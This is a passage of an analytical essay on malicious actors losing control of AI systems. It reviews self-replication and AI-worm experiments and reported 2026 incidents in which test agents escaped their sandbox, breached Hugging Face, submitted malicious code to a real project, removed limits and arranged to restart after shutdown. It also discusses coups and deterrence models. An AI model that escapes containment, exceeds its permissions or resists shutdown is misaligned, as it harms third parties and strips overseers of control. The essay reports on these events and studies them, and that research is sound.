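The simplest experiment is to tell an AI to copy itself. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University did this with 32 open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, connecting each model to a program that let it type commands into a computer. A copy counted only if it ran separately from the original and responded to requests. Each model had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

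The researchers had told these systems to copy themselves, and the systems already had access to the destination computer. An owner who wanted more copies would have wanted this result. But Pan and colleagues also gave a system an unrelated task without mentioning copying. While working on it, the system came across signs that people meant to shut it down. In some trials, it copied itself to another machine so that it could continue pursuing its goal. Russell expects a capable machine with a fixed objective to behave this way. However, a few successes show only that this can happen, and the models date from 2024 and January 2025.

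In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated whether five leading models could self-replicate. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. The models posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. AISI reported that models were consistently good at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

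The two results are more compatible than they seem. In the Fudan study, a single copy running on an available computer counted as a success. One of the RepliBench tasks also tests whether that copy can make another copy, which is necessary for a population of copies to grow.

By May 2026, models could also break into other computers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested whether an agent could attack a vulnerable computer, copy a model's weights onto it and start a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. A successful copy could then attack another machine.

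Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, at 81%, but it was installing a Qwen model, not itself. Anthropic could ban anyone who used Claude this way, but the Qwen copies would keep running because they don't depend on Claude.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, doubts these results would hold at a real company with even moderate monitoring. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as calling many of the test environments "soft jelly". His criticism applies to nearly all research on AI worms, including the most ambitious experiment so far.

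### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe a worm they built at the University of Toronto around an open-weight model from 2025. The model fits on one data-centre chip, and they did not retrain it. The worm examined each machine it reached, guessed at a weakness, wrote an attack to suit, and tried something else if the attack failed, rather than working through a fixed list of attacks.

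The researchers released it 15 times on a sealed-off network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, Windows computers, a printer and a camera, and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it identified weaknesses in 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1, and spread to 20.4, or 62% of the network. In two runs, it reached a seventh generation of copies.

Individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded 44% of the time. Most failures came from mistakes in the model's code, even when it had chosen a sensible attack. But if one copy failed, another could try the same machine later. Some machines were much harder to take over than others. All 15 attempts on one machine succeeded, but only one of 54 attempts on another did.

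The worm took about five days to reach half the network. That is an average growth rate of 0.56 a day, close to the 0.5 in the earlier model of growth and recall. However, the early growth looked more linear than exponential. Ordinary worms can spread far faster because they don't need hundreds of requests to a language model for every target.

The worm was slow, but it could attack machines in ways that its builders had not programmed. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm did not discover these flaws, but when given published information about them, it took control in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its announcement leaves administrators very little time to install the fix.

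The network was easy for the worm to attack because every machine had at least one weakness, none had security software, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues say they were testing the worm's reasoning, not whether it could find rare targets or survive against active defenders. They also left out features that would have helped it hide.

Another limitation, which matters more for the question of control, is that the worm did not run its language model on captured machines in the 15 main runs. Guan and colleagues stress that doing so leaves a worm like this with no central point that anyone can switch off. To save on hardware, though, they had the copies send their requests back to the first machine, which passed them to a shared pool of 30 chips. Whoever ran the pool could have cut off every copy's reasoning at once. In a separate test on machines with suitable chips, the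 worm set up its own model and a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts, but the researchers had given it the passwords. So each part has worked, but the main runs did not test them all together.

### Stopping the worm

The Toronto worm mostly did what the researchers had built it to do, which was to spread as far as it could. In some runs, however, it removed a limit they had set. The barriers around the simulated network contained the worm because they ran on a layer of the system that it could not reach.

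A worm like this might also remove a built-in expiry date, such as the one in Stuxnet. The Toronto team could isolate the whole experiment, but a criminal who releases a worm onto strangers' machines can't. Guan and colleagues suggest that a state could in principle combine this kind of worm with careful selection of targets. The state would then have to ensure that the worm didn't change the selection rules.

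The closest case to a failed recall occurred in a run that the researchers excluded from their results. They had mistakenly included the network's administrator passwords with the worm, which found them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down the copies by hand but missed one. That copy still had the passwords, and the outbreak started again.

The surviving copy was missed because the people trying to stop it lost count, not because it refused an order. They lost count even though they owned all the machines and there were only 33 of them. An operator with copies on thousands of other people's computers would find it much harder to check that he had stopped them all. In two runs, copies also arranged to restart after someone shut them down, which nobody had asked them to do.

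### Small models on cheap devices

A worm that depends on data-centre chips can run its model only on machines that have them. In a study released on 12 October 2026, Anthropic looked at whether AI could spread across much cheaper hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers connected 15 off-brand television boxes, costing about $55 each, and ran one model across all of them. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

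In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. The researchers then tested the whole cycle of finding a device, installing a model on it and moving to the next, using eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The researchers had left the devices without password protection, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

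GLM-5.2 didn't copy itself either, because it takes up more than a terabyte. It ran on a separate server and installed a far smaller model on each device. Smaller models could do parts of the sequence, but none completed it without GLM-5.2's help. As in the main Toronto runs, someone could have stopped the spread by switching off one central model.

Scripps News reports that copies that inherited notes from earlier attempts improved at the task, with success rates rising from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This matters for control because an operator who tested only the first generation before release would have badly underestimated how well later copies could perform.

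Anthropic forecasts that if small models keep improving at their past rate, one with about 30 billion parameters will manage the full sequence by the end of 2026. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that Anthropic expects small models that spread their own weights to appear soon after. Two existing results make the forecast more plausible. Qwen3.6-27B, which is already below that size, copied itself in a third of its attempts in Palisade's experiment, though it ran on a data-centre chip. Guan and colleagues found that when the program around a small model supplied the right information at each step, the model could do much more than earlier tests had suggested.

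The hardware is probably the bigger obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports that the 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host at the speed of the television boxes. Kimwolf, an ordinary network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines at its peak. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size would provide about as much computing power for running AI as 40 H100s, which are data-centre chips from the previous generation.

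A criminal who wanted that much computing power could rent it far more easily. With television boxes, no cloud company can cut him off by closing his account, but he also has no account he can close to shut the system down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In all these experiments, the agents stayed inside networks that researchers had prepared, but in July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of such a network.

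OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to have no access to the public internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions to their exercises. From 8 July they used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, where they found login details that people had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

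Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their goal was to solve the exercises, and stealing the answers was one way to do it. One of the world's leading AI companies had repeated King Midas's mistake by setting a goal that rewarded the wrong thing, and its agents were skilled enough to find a route it had not considered. This happened without a malicious owner or any training in malice, and it is better evidence for Russell's view of fixed objectives than any of the worm experiments.

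They had also attacked OpenAI. On 26 June, agents took over an internal service that supplied them with software, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. This should worry even a malicious actor who doesn't care what his agents do to strangers. If his own computers hold something that would help his agents reach their goal, they have the same reason to break into those.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents began leaving each other notes on the same internal service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the end of the month. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the hacking exercises, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the failure on 4 July, the company took the service offline, made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

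OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after that. By then Hugging Face had already found the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack and its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face still did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

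OpenAI therefore only partly lost control of its agents. They were doing things it had not intended, and for most of the time it didn't know it needed to stop them, but they were part of its own tests, which it could shut down.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

AISI had a similar surprise that month after running a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. The institute found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs, as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions.

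In one case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The developer rejected it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world and said the test conditions did not reflect how customers use the model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into Fable 5, a related model that is generally available.

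AISI detected the attacks on 28 July. It has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. An operator who kept no such records might never learn what his agents had done.

Anthropic has found four other incidents involving Claude. Three turned up in a search of roughly 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The search missed some relevant records, including that of the fourth incident, from January 2026. Three in 141,000 is a far smaller fraction than 10 in 122, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the model and the task. AISI's challenge may have been unusually likely to provoke such behavior.

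### Was it just negligence?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Scripps News that it is "nonsense" for a company to say its AI went rogue and deny being at fault. He wants AI developers to be liable for harm, as makers of other products are.

Someone watching closely could probably have stopped most of the July 2026 attacks early. OpenAI saw an alert and let the run continue. Anthropic's four incidents happened because someone had mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. iTnews reports that AISI is now building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls into its tests, which suggests that the July test would have benefited from more of both.

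But people often lose control through negligence, so negligence doesn't rule out the other explanation. Morris was careless too, and he still lost control of his worm. Negligence also doesn't account for everything the agents did. At OpenAI, they found new flaws in software the company was relying on to contain them, including a second way out after the company had closed the first.

OpenAI points out that its models were running without the safeguards that protect its products. That is a fair defence of the products, so these incidents are poor evidence about what would happen to an ordinary customer. They are much better evidence about a malicious actor, who would remove the safeguards and connect the system to the internet on purpose, and who would be unlikely to have OpenAI's security staff.

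The comparison is imperfect because these tests pushed very capable models to solve hard hacking problems, and some of OpenAI's earlier training tasks were accidentally impossible. An agent under such pressure has more reason to look for an unintended route than one that writes fraudulent letters. Criminals whose work is easy for their AI may never see this behaviour, but those who give an agent a difficult target and tell it to succeed by any means should see it more often.

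### The missing case

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a malicious actor losing control of an AI system that then kept itself running. The spies who used Claude in 2025 were malicious, but they kept control of it until Anthropic banned them. OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents, but Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported. The worms that copied themselves did so in laboratories. Anthropic has looked for the ingredients of a rogue replicator but has not yet seen a complete one, Scripps News reports.

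It is hard to say how reassuring this is, because criminals don't publish incident reports and victims may be unable to tell whether an agent is still following orders. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events but could not identify the attacker until OpenAI came forward. If the agents had belonged to a criminal gang, it would have kept quiet, and investigators might never have learned whether anyone still controlled them.

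An AI system that had sustained itself for months and grown large would need a lot of computing power and produce a lot of network traffic, so somebody would probably have noticed it. A large one is therefore unlikely to exist, but a gang could have lost control of a small one for a few days without anyone else finding out.

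## Is a scheme that fails more dangerous than one that succeeds?

Russell thinks a malicious scheme involving AI could do more harm if it fails than if it succeeds, but he doesn't spell out why. Most crimes do less harm when they fail, as when a bank robber panics and runs away before getting into the vault.

His reason is probably that most malicious people want something limited. An extortionist who attacks a hospital's computers wants money and has little reason to continue once the hospital pays. A general who wants a province can accept a surrender. Their victims can also bargain with them, threaten them or have them arrested. But if the extortionist's AI escapes with the goal of shutting down hospitals and the means to do it, no person can decide when it should stop.

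But an escaped system may pose only a limited danger, because it may be too weak to do much or may lose its computers within a day. And some people's aims have no limit. So Russell's fourth claim could be true of some schemes and false of others.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a successful extortion scheme does 1 unit of harm and a successful plan to kill everyone does 1,000. The plan to kill everyone is much less likely to succeed. All the figures here are invented.

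| | Extortion | Plan to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 1% |
| Harm if it succeeds | 1 | 1,000 |
| **Expected harm from success** | **0.6** | **10** |
| Chance that the AI escapes | 5% | 20% |
| Harm if the AI escapes | 100 | 10 |
| **Expected harm from escape** | **5** | **2** |

Otherwise the scheme fails without doing harm, which happens 35% of the time with the extortion and 79% of the time with the plan to kill everyone.

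The extortion scheme is 12 times as likely to succeed as to end with the AI escaping, yet most of its expected harm comes from escape. Most of the expected harm from the plan to kill everyone comes from the 1% chance that it works. The low figure for escape under that plan assumes that an AI that escapes usually drops the plan or fails to carry it out.

In general, if success has probability *p*ₛ and does harm *H*ₛ, and escape has probability *p*ₑ and does harm *H*ₑ, escape is the greater danger whenever

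*H*ₑ / *H*ₛ > *p*ₛ / *p*ₑ.

The right-hand side is 12 for the extortion scheme, so an escape has to do more than 12 times the harm of a successful extortion. It is one-twentieth for the plan to kill everyone, so an escape has to do more than 50 units of harm.

Whether failure or success is more dangerous therefore depends on what the actor wants and, heavily, on how much harm an escaped AI could do. If an escape did 100 units of harm in the second example, as it does in the first, it would contribute 20 units of expected harm, more than success would. If an escape did only 10 units in the first example, it would contribute 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 from success.

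The comparison also depends on how many people attempt each kind of scheme. With the figures in the table, two extortion schemes for every plan to kill everyone are enough to make escape the larger danger overall, by 12 units of harm to 11.2. Extortionists are surely far more common than that, so Russell could be right about malicious actors as a group but wrong about the worst of them. But if an extortionist's escaped AI does only 10 units of harm, escape is not the larger danger overall, however many extortionists there are.

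Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would object to treating such figures as forecasts. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. These are good reasons not to base a policy on the 5 or the 10, but the calculations are still useful for finding out what two people disagree about, which in this case is likely to be the harm from an escape.

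### Past accidents and present evidence

Weapons have harmed their makers' own side before. On 2 April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died, most of whom had lived or worked downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Thirteen years later, in 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A malicious actor who lost control of an AI would have a similar reason to lie about it, and the lie would leave everyone else less time to respond.

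The leak was still far less deadly than a deliberate attack with a large stock of the same spores could have been. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the death toll depended on how much escaped and which way the wind blew. The amount that escaped would not limit the deaths from a contagious disease, or the harm from an AI that can copy itself.

Self-copying programs have varied in how much unintended harm they did. Stuxnet did little harm to bystanders. NotPetya was aimed mainly at Ukraine, but it cost just four victims elsewhere more than $1 billion. Morris intended hardly any harm, roughly like the extortionist in the first example, so nearly all the harm from his worm was unplanned. None of these programs could plan, however, so they are a poor guide to how much harm an escaped AI might do.

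The two broadest recent assessments of AI risk find much more evidence of planned harm than of loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, criminals and state-associated attackers are already using AI. Its use in scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, though nobody has good data on how common these are. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also finds that current systems lack the capabilities that would lead to a loss of control, but are improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

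That judgment rests on evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't account for the AI worms of 2026 or the break-in at Hugging Face. It also uses the strict definition of loss of control, so an AI that had escaped only its owner's control would not count.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, takes a similar view. It puts misuse and crime among the most pressing concerns because they are already doing real harm. It places loss of control among the catastrophic risks, which could have far-reaching consequences but whose triggers are not well understood. It recommends a quick response to frequent harms, and testing and shutdown mechanisms before deployment to guard against irreversible ones.

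Neither assessment contradicts Russell. They rank misuse first because of its current effects, whereas he was writing about systems much more capable than today's. In the formula, *H*ₑ has been small so far, and he expects it to grow.

### When obedience is the danger

Some researchers worry at least as much about an AI that does exactly what its owner wants. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* has separate categories for weaponization by criminals and by states. In one example, someone repurposes a program for piloting delivery drones to carry explosives. In another, someone changes a therapy program's goal to causing psychological trauma. On states, Critch and Russell warn that drone warfare technology is not far from allowing mass killing. All of this could happen without anyone losing control of the AI. *TASRA* doesn't rank these risks above accidents, so it doesn't retract what Russell wrote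 in 2019, but it does treat successful misuse as a large-scale danger in its own right.

A coup is probably the clearest case of a scheme that is most dangerous when it works. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what a small group could do with AI that surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse an order. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need their consent, and strikes would be much less effective.

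The head of an AI company could also have his AI workforce build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into their successors. If the armed forces later adopted these systems, they would unknowingly be giving weapons to systems loyal to him. He might not need to control many weapons, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to try to seize power with AI are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They are much better placed than an isolated outsider because they have legitimate access to the best systems and skilled staff who can make those systems obey. Better obedience makes the scheme more likely to succeed and the AI less likely to escape control, but success could produce a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

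If the AI escapes, the outcome might even be better than if it had obeyed. Davidson (2025) leans towards this view in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note. Developers reward AI models for being kind and honest, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. People who would seize power are also likely to be worse than average, and some are sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI.

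Davidson also gives reasons on the other side. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one important way, so it too would probably be worse than average. And future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting the job done and do little to teach kindness. Such a model might use the future for things of almost no value to people.

His argument doesn't transfer well to Russell's case, because he has in mind an AI whose developers tried to make it good, and Dr. Evil may have spent months training his to be bad. If a malicious actor downloads a model trained to be good and only removes its refusals, the AI that escapes his control may be less cruel than he is. There is no reason to expect this if he trained it to have what Russell calls evil objectives.

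A coup attempt could also make an escape more likely. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that most people would oppose the plotter's plans, so he can't easily ask them to supervise his AI systems. He has to let the systems seize power and trust them to hand it over to him.

The same discussion includes a related and uncomfortable argument. Suppose a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and would prevent one by ending the race between developers. Anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% would then have a reason to welcome the coup. The reply is that a coup succeeds only if the AI gives the power back, and if it does, an AI takeover was probably unlikely anyway. If it does not, the attempt has made things worse. This reply seems right, though it assumes that an AI that obeys during the coup will keep obeying afterwards.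 Another participant suggests that a misaligned AI might keep the new dictator in place while he was useful, which would make it hard to say whether his scheme had succeeded or failed.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences against misuse and misalignment are largely the same. If they are right, it matters less which danger is greater. For example, a bank that has fixed its software is harder for an AI to break into, whether or not a person is still directing the AI.

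Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often can't tell whether a task is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or the start of a fraud, and only the person who asked for it knows which. Training models to refuse therefore offers limited protection, and the main defences have to be downstream, where the attack arrives. Defences against fraudulent emails include spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, and those against biological weapons include checks on who is buying the materials. Narayanan and Kapoor say that hardening infrastructure and improving computer security would also help against an AI that acted against its user's wishes.

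They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. A system that took orders too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They also expect an agent that pursues one fixed goal in the open world to be more ineffective than dangerous.

That reasonably describes how a hospital or an airline adopts new software, but a malicious actor may not try a system on minor jobs first. Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment as a problem without an ill-intentioned user, so their two categories leave out someone who means to do harm and then loses control. They also exclude military AI, and with it many of the states that might release a dangerous system. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were effective enough to break into another company while pursuing an unrelated goal.

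The AI Futures Project, which forecasts much faster progress, questions in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, whether ordinary defences would hold. A good password stops most criminals but not the Israeli intelligence service. Ordinary computer security assumes that the attacker has less than a state's resources, that he can't escape the law altogether, and that the defender's own tools aren't plotting against him. A superintelligent adversary could violate all three assumptions. The group also rejects setting speculative risks aside, comparing this to claims in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic.

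How much this reply matters depends on what has escaped. Spam filters and software updates could do a lot against a gang's runaway copies of an open-weight model, especially if the defenders have better models than the gang. They would do much less against a system that outthinks everyone trying to stop it.

Even against the weaker systems, defences have to be in place beforehand. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They think the US government has done too little to protect these institutions.

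The ranking matters most for deciding who should have access to the best models. Limiting access to a few people makes it harder for an extortionist to release a model, but it also gives a would-be dictator the exclusive access he needs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* likewise finds that many misuse risks call for seemingly contradictory approaches. Some measures avoid this conflict. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, monitoring of AI systems' behavior, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training, all of which could also catch an AI that was loyal to nobody.

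## Does the risk of losing control deter those who would take it?

Russell hopes that people will come to regard creating uncontrolled AI as "a suicidal act comparable to creating pandemic organisms". A criminal or a general who believed this would have a selfish reason not to release a system he might lose control of, even if nobody was watching him. The strength of that reason depends on what he could gain, what he could lose, and how likely he thinks the loss is.

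### The actor's bet

Suppose an actor gains *G* if he keeps control of his system and loses *L* if he doesn't, and he puts the chance of losing control at *q*. Doing nothing is worth 0 to him. Releasing the system is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, which is above zero when

*q* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 1 and *L* is 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. An actor who puts the chance at 3% expects to gain 0.37, so he releases the system, while one who puts it at 10% expects to lose 1.1 and doesn't release it.

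Fear of losing control stops only the releases that look riskiest to the people considering them, and the risks from the others add up. If 100 actors each release a system with a 3% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is true even if every actor judged the odds correctly and made a sensible bet by his own standards.

Better methods of control can put other people at greater risk. Suppose engineers cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 4%. At 10%, the actor in the example left his system switched off, so it put nobody at risk. At 4%, he releases it, and other people face a 4% chance that it escapes as well as whatever he meant to do to them. They become safer again only if the engineers make escape very unlikely, and even then he can still use the obedient system against them.

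With the systems released so far, *L* has usually been small. The hobbyist whose agent scanned DN42 got a bill for $1,894. A gang whose agent stops answering can usually abandon it and start another copy of the model. If *G* is 1 and *L* is 0.5, the threshold is 67%, which would deter hardly anyone. Russell means future systems whose escape would endanger their owners. But people who have often lost control of weak systems with little harm to themselves may not notice when the potential loss grows.

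### Who would go ahead anyway?

A person who wants a catastrophe doesn't count it as a loss if the AI escapes and causes one. For him *L* is zero or negative, so no value of *q* deters him, even if he would rather keep control until the killing is certain.

Other actors expect most of the harm to fall on someone else. If an escape does 20 units of harm but the person responsible suffers only one of them, the highest risk of escape he would accept rises from 4.8% to 50%. The people behind NotPetya seem to have thought this way about harm to companies outside Ukraine.

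An AI escape that killed everyone might not frighten a selfish man much more than an ordinary risk of death. He can lose only his own life and the people and things he cares about, so if he cares about nobody else, the deaths of eight billion strangers add nothing to *L*. Warning him that uncontrolled AI is suicidal appeals to his fear of dying, which doesn't grow with the number of other people killed. Soldiers and armed robbers already accept some risk of being killed, often for modest rewards.

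Desperate actors have a different reason to go ahead, because they will also lose something if they do nothing. If an actor expects to lose *D* by holding back, his threshold becomes (*G* + *D*) / (*G* + *L*). With *D* at 10 and the other figures as before, it is 52%. Once *D* reaches 20, an escape would be no worse for him than defeat, so he goes ahead whatever the odds. A ruler who expects his enemies to hang him next month might well reason like this.

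Decent people can also decide to take a catastrophic risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues calculated that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ending all life on Earth, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and Bostrom thinks they might have decided to test the bomb.

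Finally, an actor may get *q* wrong. Bostrom also describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for which American scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. These scientists were expert physicists with a good theory of what they were building, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI will stop obeying its owner.

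A malicious actor is less able to correct such a mistake. He can't ask outsiders to check his estimate without revealing his plan, and his accomplices may not want to tell him the plan is too dangerous. If he wants to believe that *q* is low, he can also find reassurance in Narayanan and Kapoor, although they were not writing about malicious actors.

### One mistake is enough

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said that they "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives this as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value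 is the most likely to take it, so the action can happen even if the group's average judgment is right.

Suppose that releasing a certain system is a bad bet for all *N* actors who could do it, and that each independently has a chance *p* of misjudging *q* badly enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 100 actors each have an independent 2% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Self-deterrence would restrain 98 of them on average, but at least one would probably still release an unsafe AI.

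Bostrom and colleagues modeled agents who want only the common good but who each make a random error in estimating the value of an action. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about half. Applying the model to criminals extends their argument, but the arithmetic still holds as long as each actor decides alone and one release is enough to cause the harm.

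The mistakes also have to be independent, which is more doubtful. People who download the same model and read the same safety tests may all be wrong in the same way. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance of at least one release in the example would fall from 87% to 2%, but in that 2% of cases all 100 actors would release their systems. The real chance is probably between those two figures.

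Bostrom and colleagues propose several solutions. The members of a group can pool their evidence, vote, or leave the decision to one person, and then abide by the result even if they disagree. This might work for scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous discovery, but rival gangs seem unlikely to decide together which crimes are too risky.

Another remedy comes from auctions and requires no goodwill. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, so a sensible bidder offers less than he thinks it is worth. Similarly, an extortionist who finds that nobody else has released a certain kind of system should wonder whether the others know something he doesn't. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone agent should act whenever he estimates the value of acting to be above 0, but if there are four agents, each should act only when his estimate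 is above 1.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, likewise objects to treating the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously, which weakens the curse. That seems right, but it helps less with malicious actors, since the people most likely to go ahead are also the least likely to doubt their own estimates. An extortionist also rarely knows how many others turned down the same opportunity, and he may assume that they lacked the skill or the nerve.

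*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, citing a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly favour conformity. Many advances came from dissidents whose contemporaries wanted to stop them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. This is a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it hardly defends an extortionist. It matters more for the few people who would like AI to replace humanity, because they may see themselves as dissidents of this kind.

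### People whom no risk deters

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He lists hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion and curiosity among their possible motives. He argues that people differ so much that a small fraction of them would choose almost any given action, however immoral or self-defeating. The risk then depends on whether anyone in that fraction has the means to do it.

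The more damage one success does, the harder the means can be to obtain and still threaten civilization. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such teams could each make a single small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilization would probably end within a few years. Like the pathogen, a self-copying AI would need to be released only once, although no AI released so far could do remotely as much harm.

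Sotos, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), offers a way to put numbers on this. Suppose *E* actors are able to end civilization, and each has a chance *P* of doing so in any given year. Civilization survives the year with probability (1 − *P*)^*E*, which is close to e^(−*EP*) when *P* is small. The median survival time, which civilization has an even chance of exceeding, is therefore about

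0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years,

since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.7. A million actors with a one-in-a-billion chance each give a median of about 700 years. A single actor who is certain to act gives zero. Sotos allows machine intelligences to count among the actors, so an AI able to end civilization would add to the total just as a person would.

The model gives some idea of how much self-deterrence could help, though the 700 years is not a forecast, because nobody knows either number and both would change over the centuries. In the example, everybody's chances add up to 0.1% a year. Suppose nine-tenths of this comes from people who would hold back if they understood the danger, and one-tenth from the apocalyptic residual. Deterring everyone in the larger group would lengthen the median from 700 years to 7,000. After that, more fear would achieve nothing, and any further improvement would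 have to come from keeping the means away from the rest.

### What happened with biological weapons

Russell's comparison with pandemic organisms makes the history of biological weapons relevant. The United States gave up these weapons on 25 November 1969, and President Nixon's reasons sounded much like self-deterrence. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of global epidemics.

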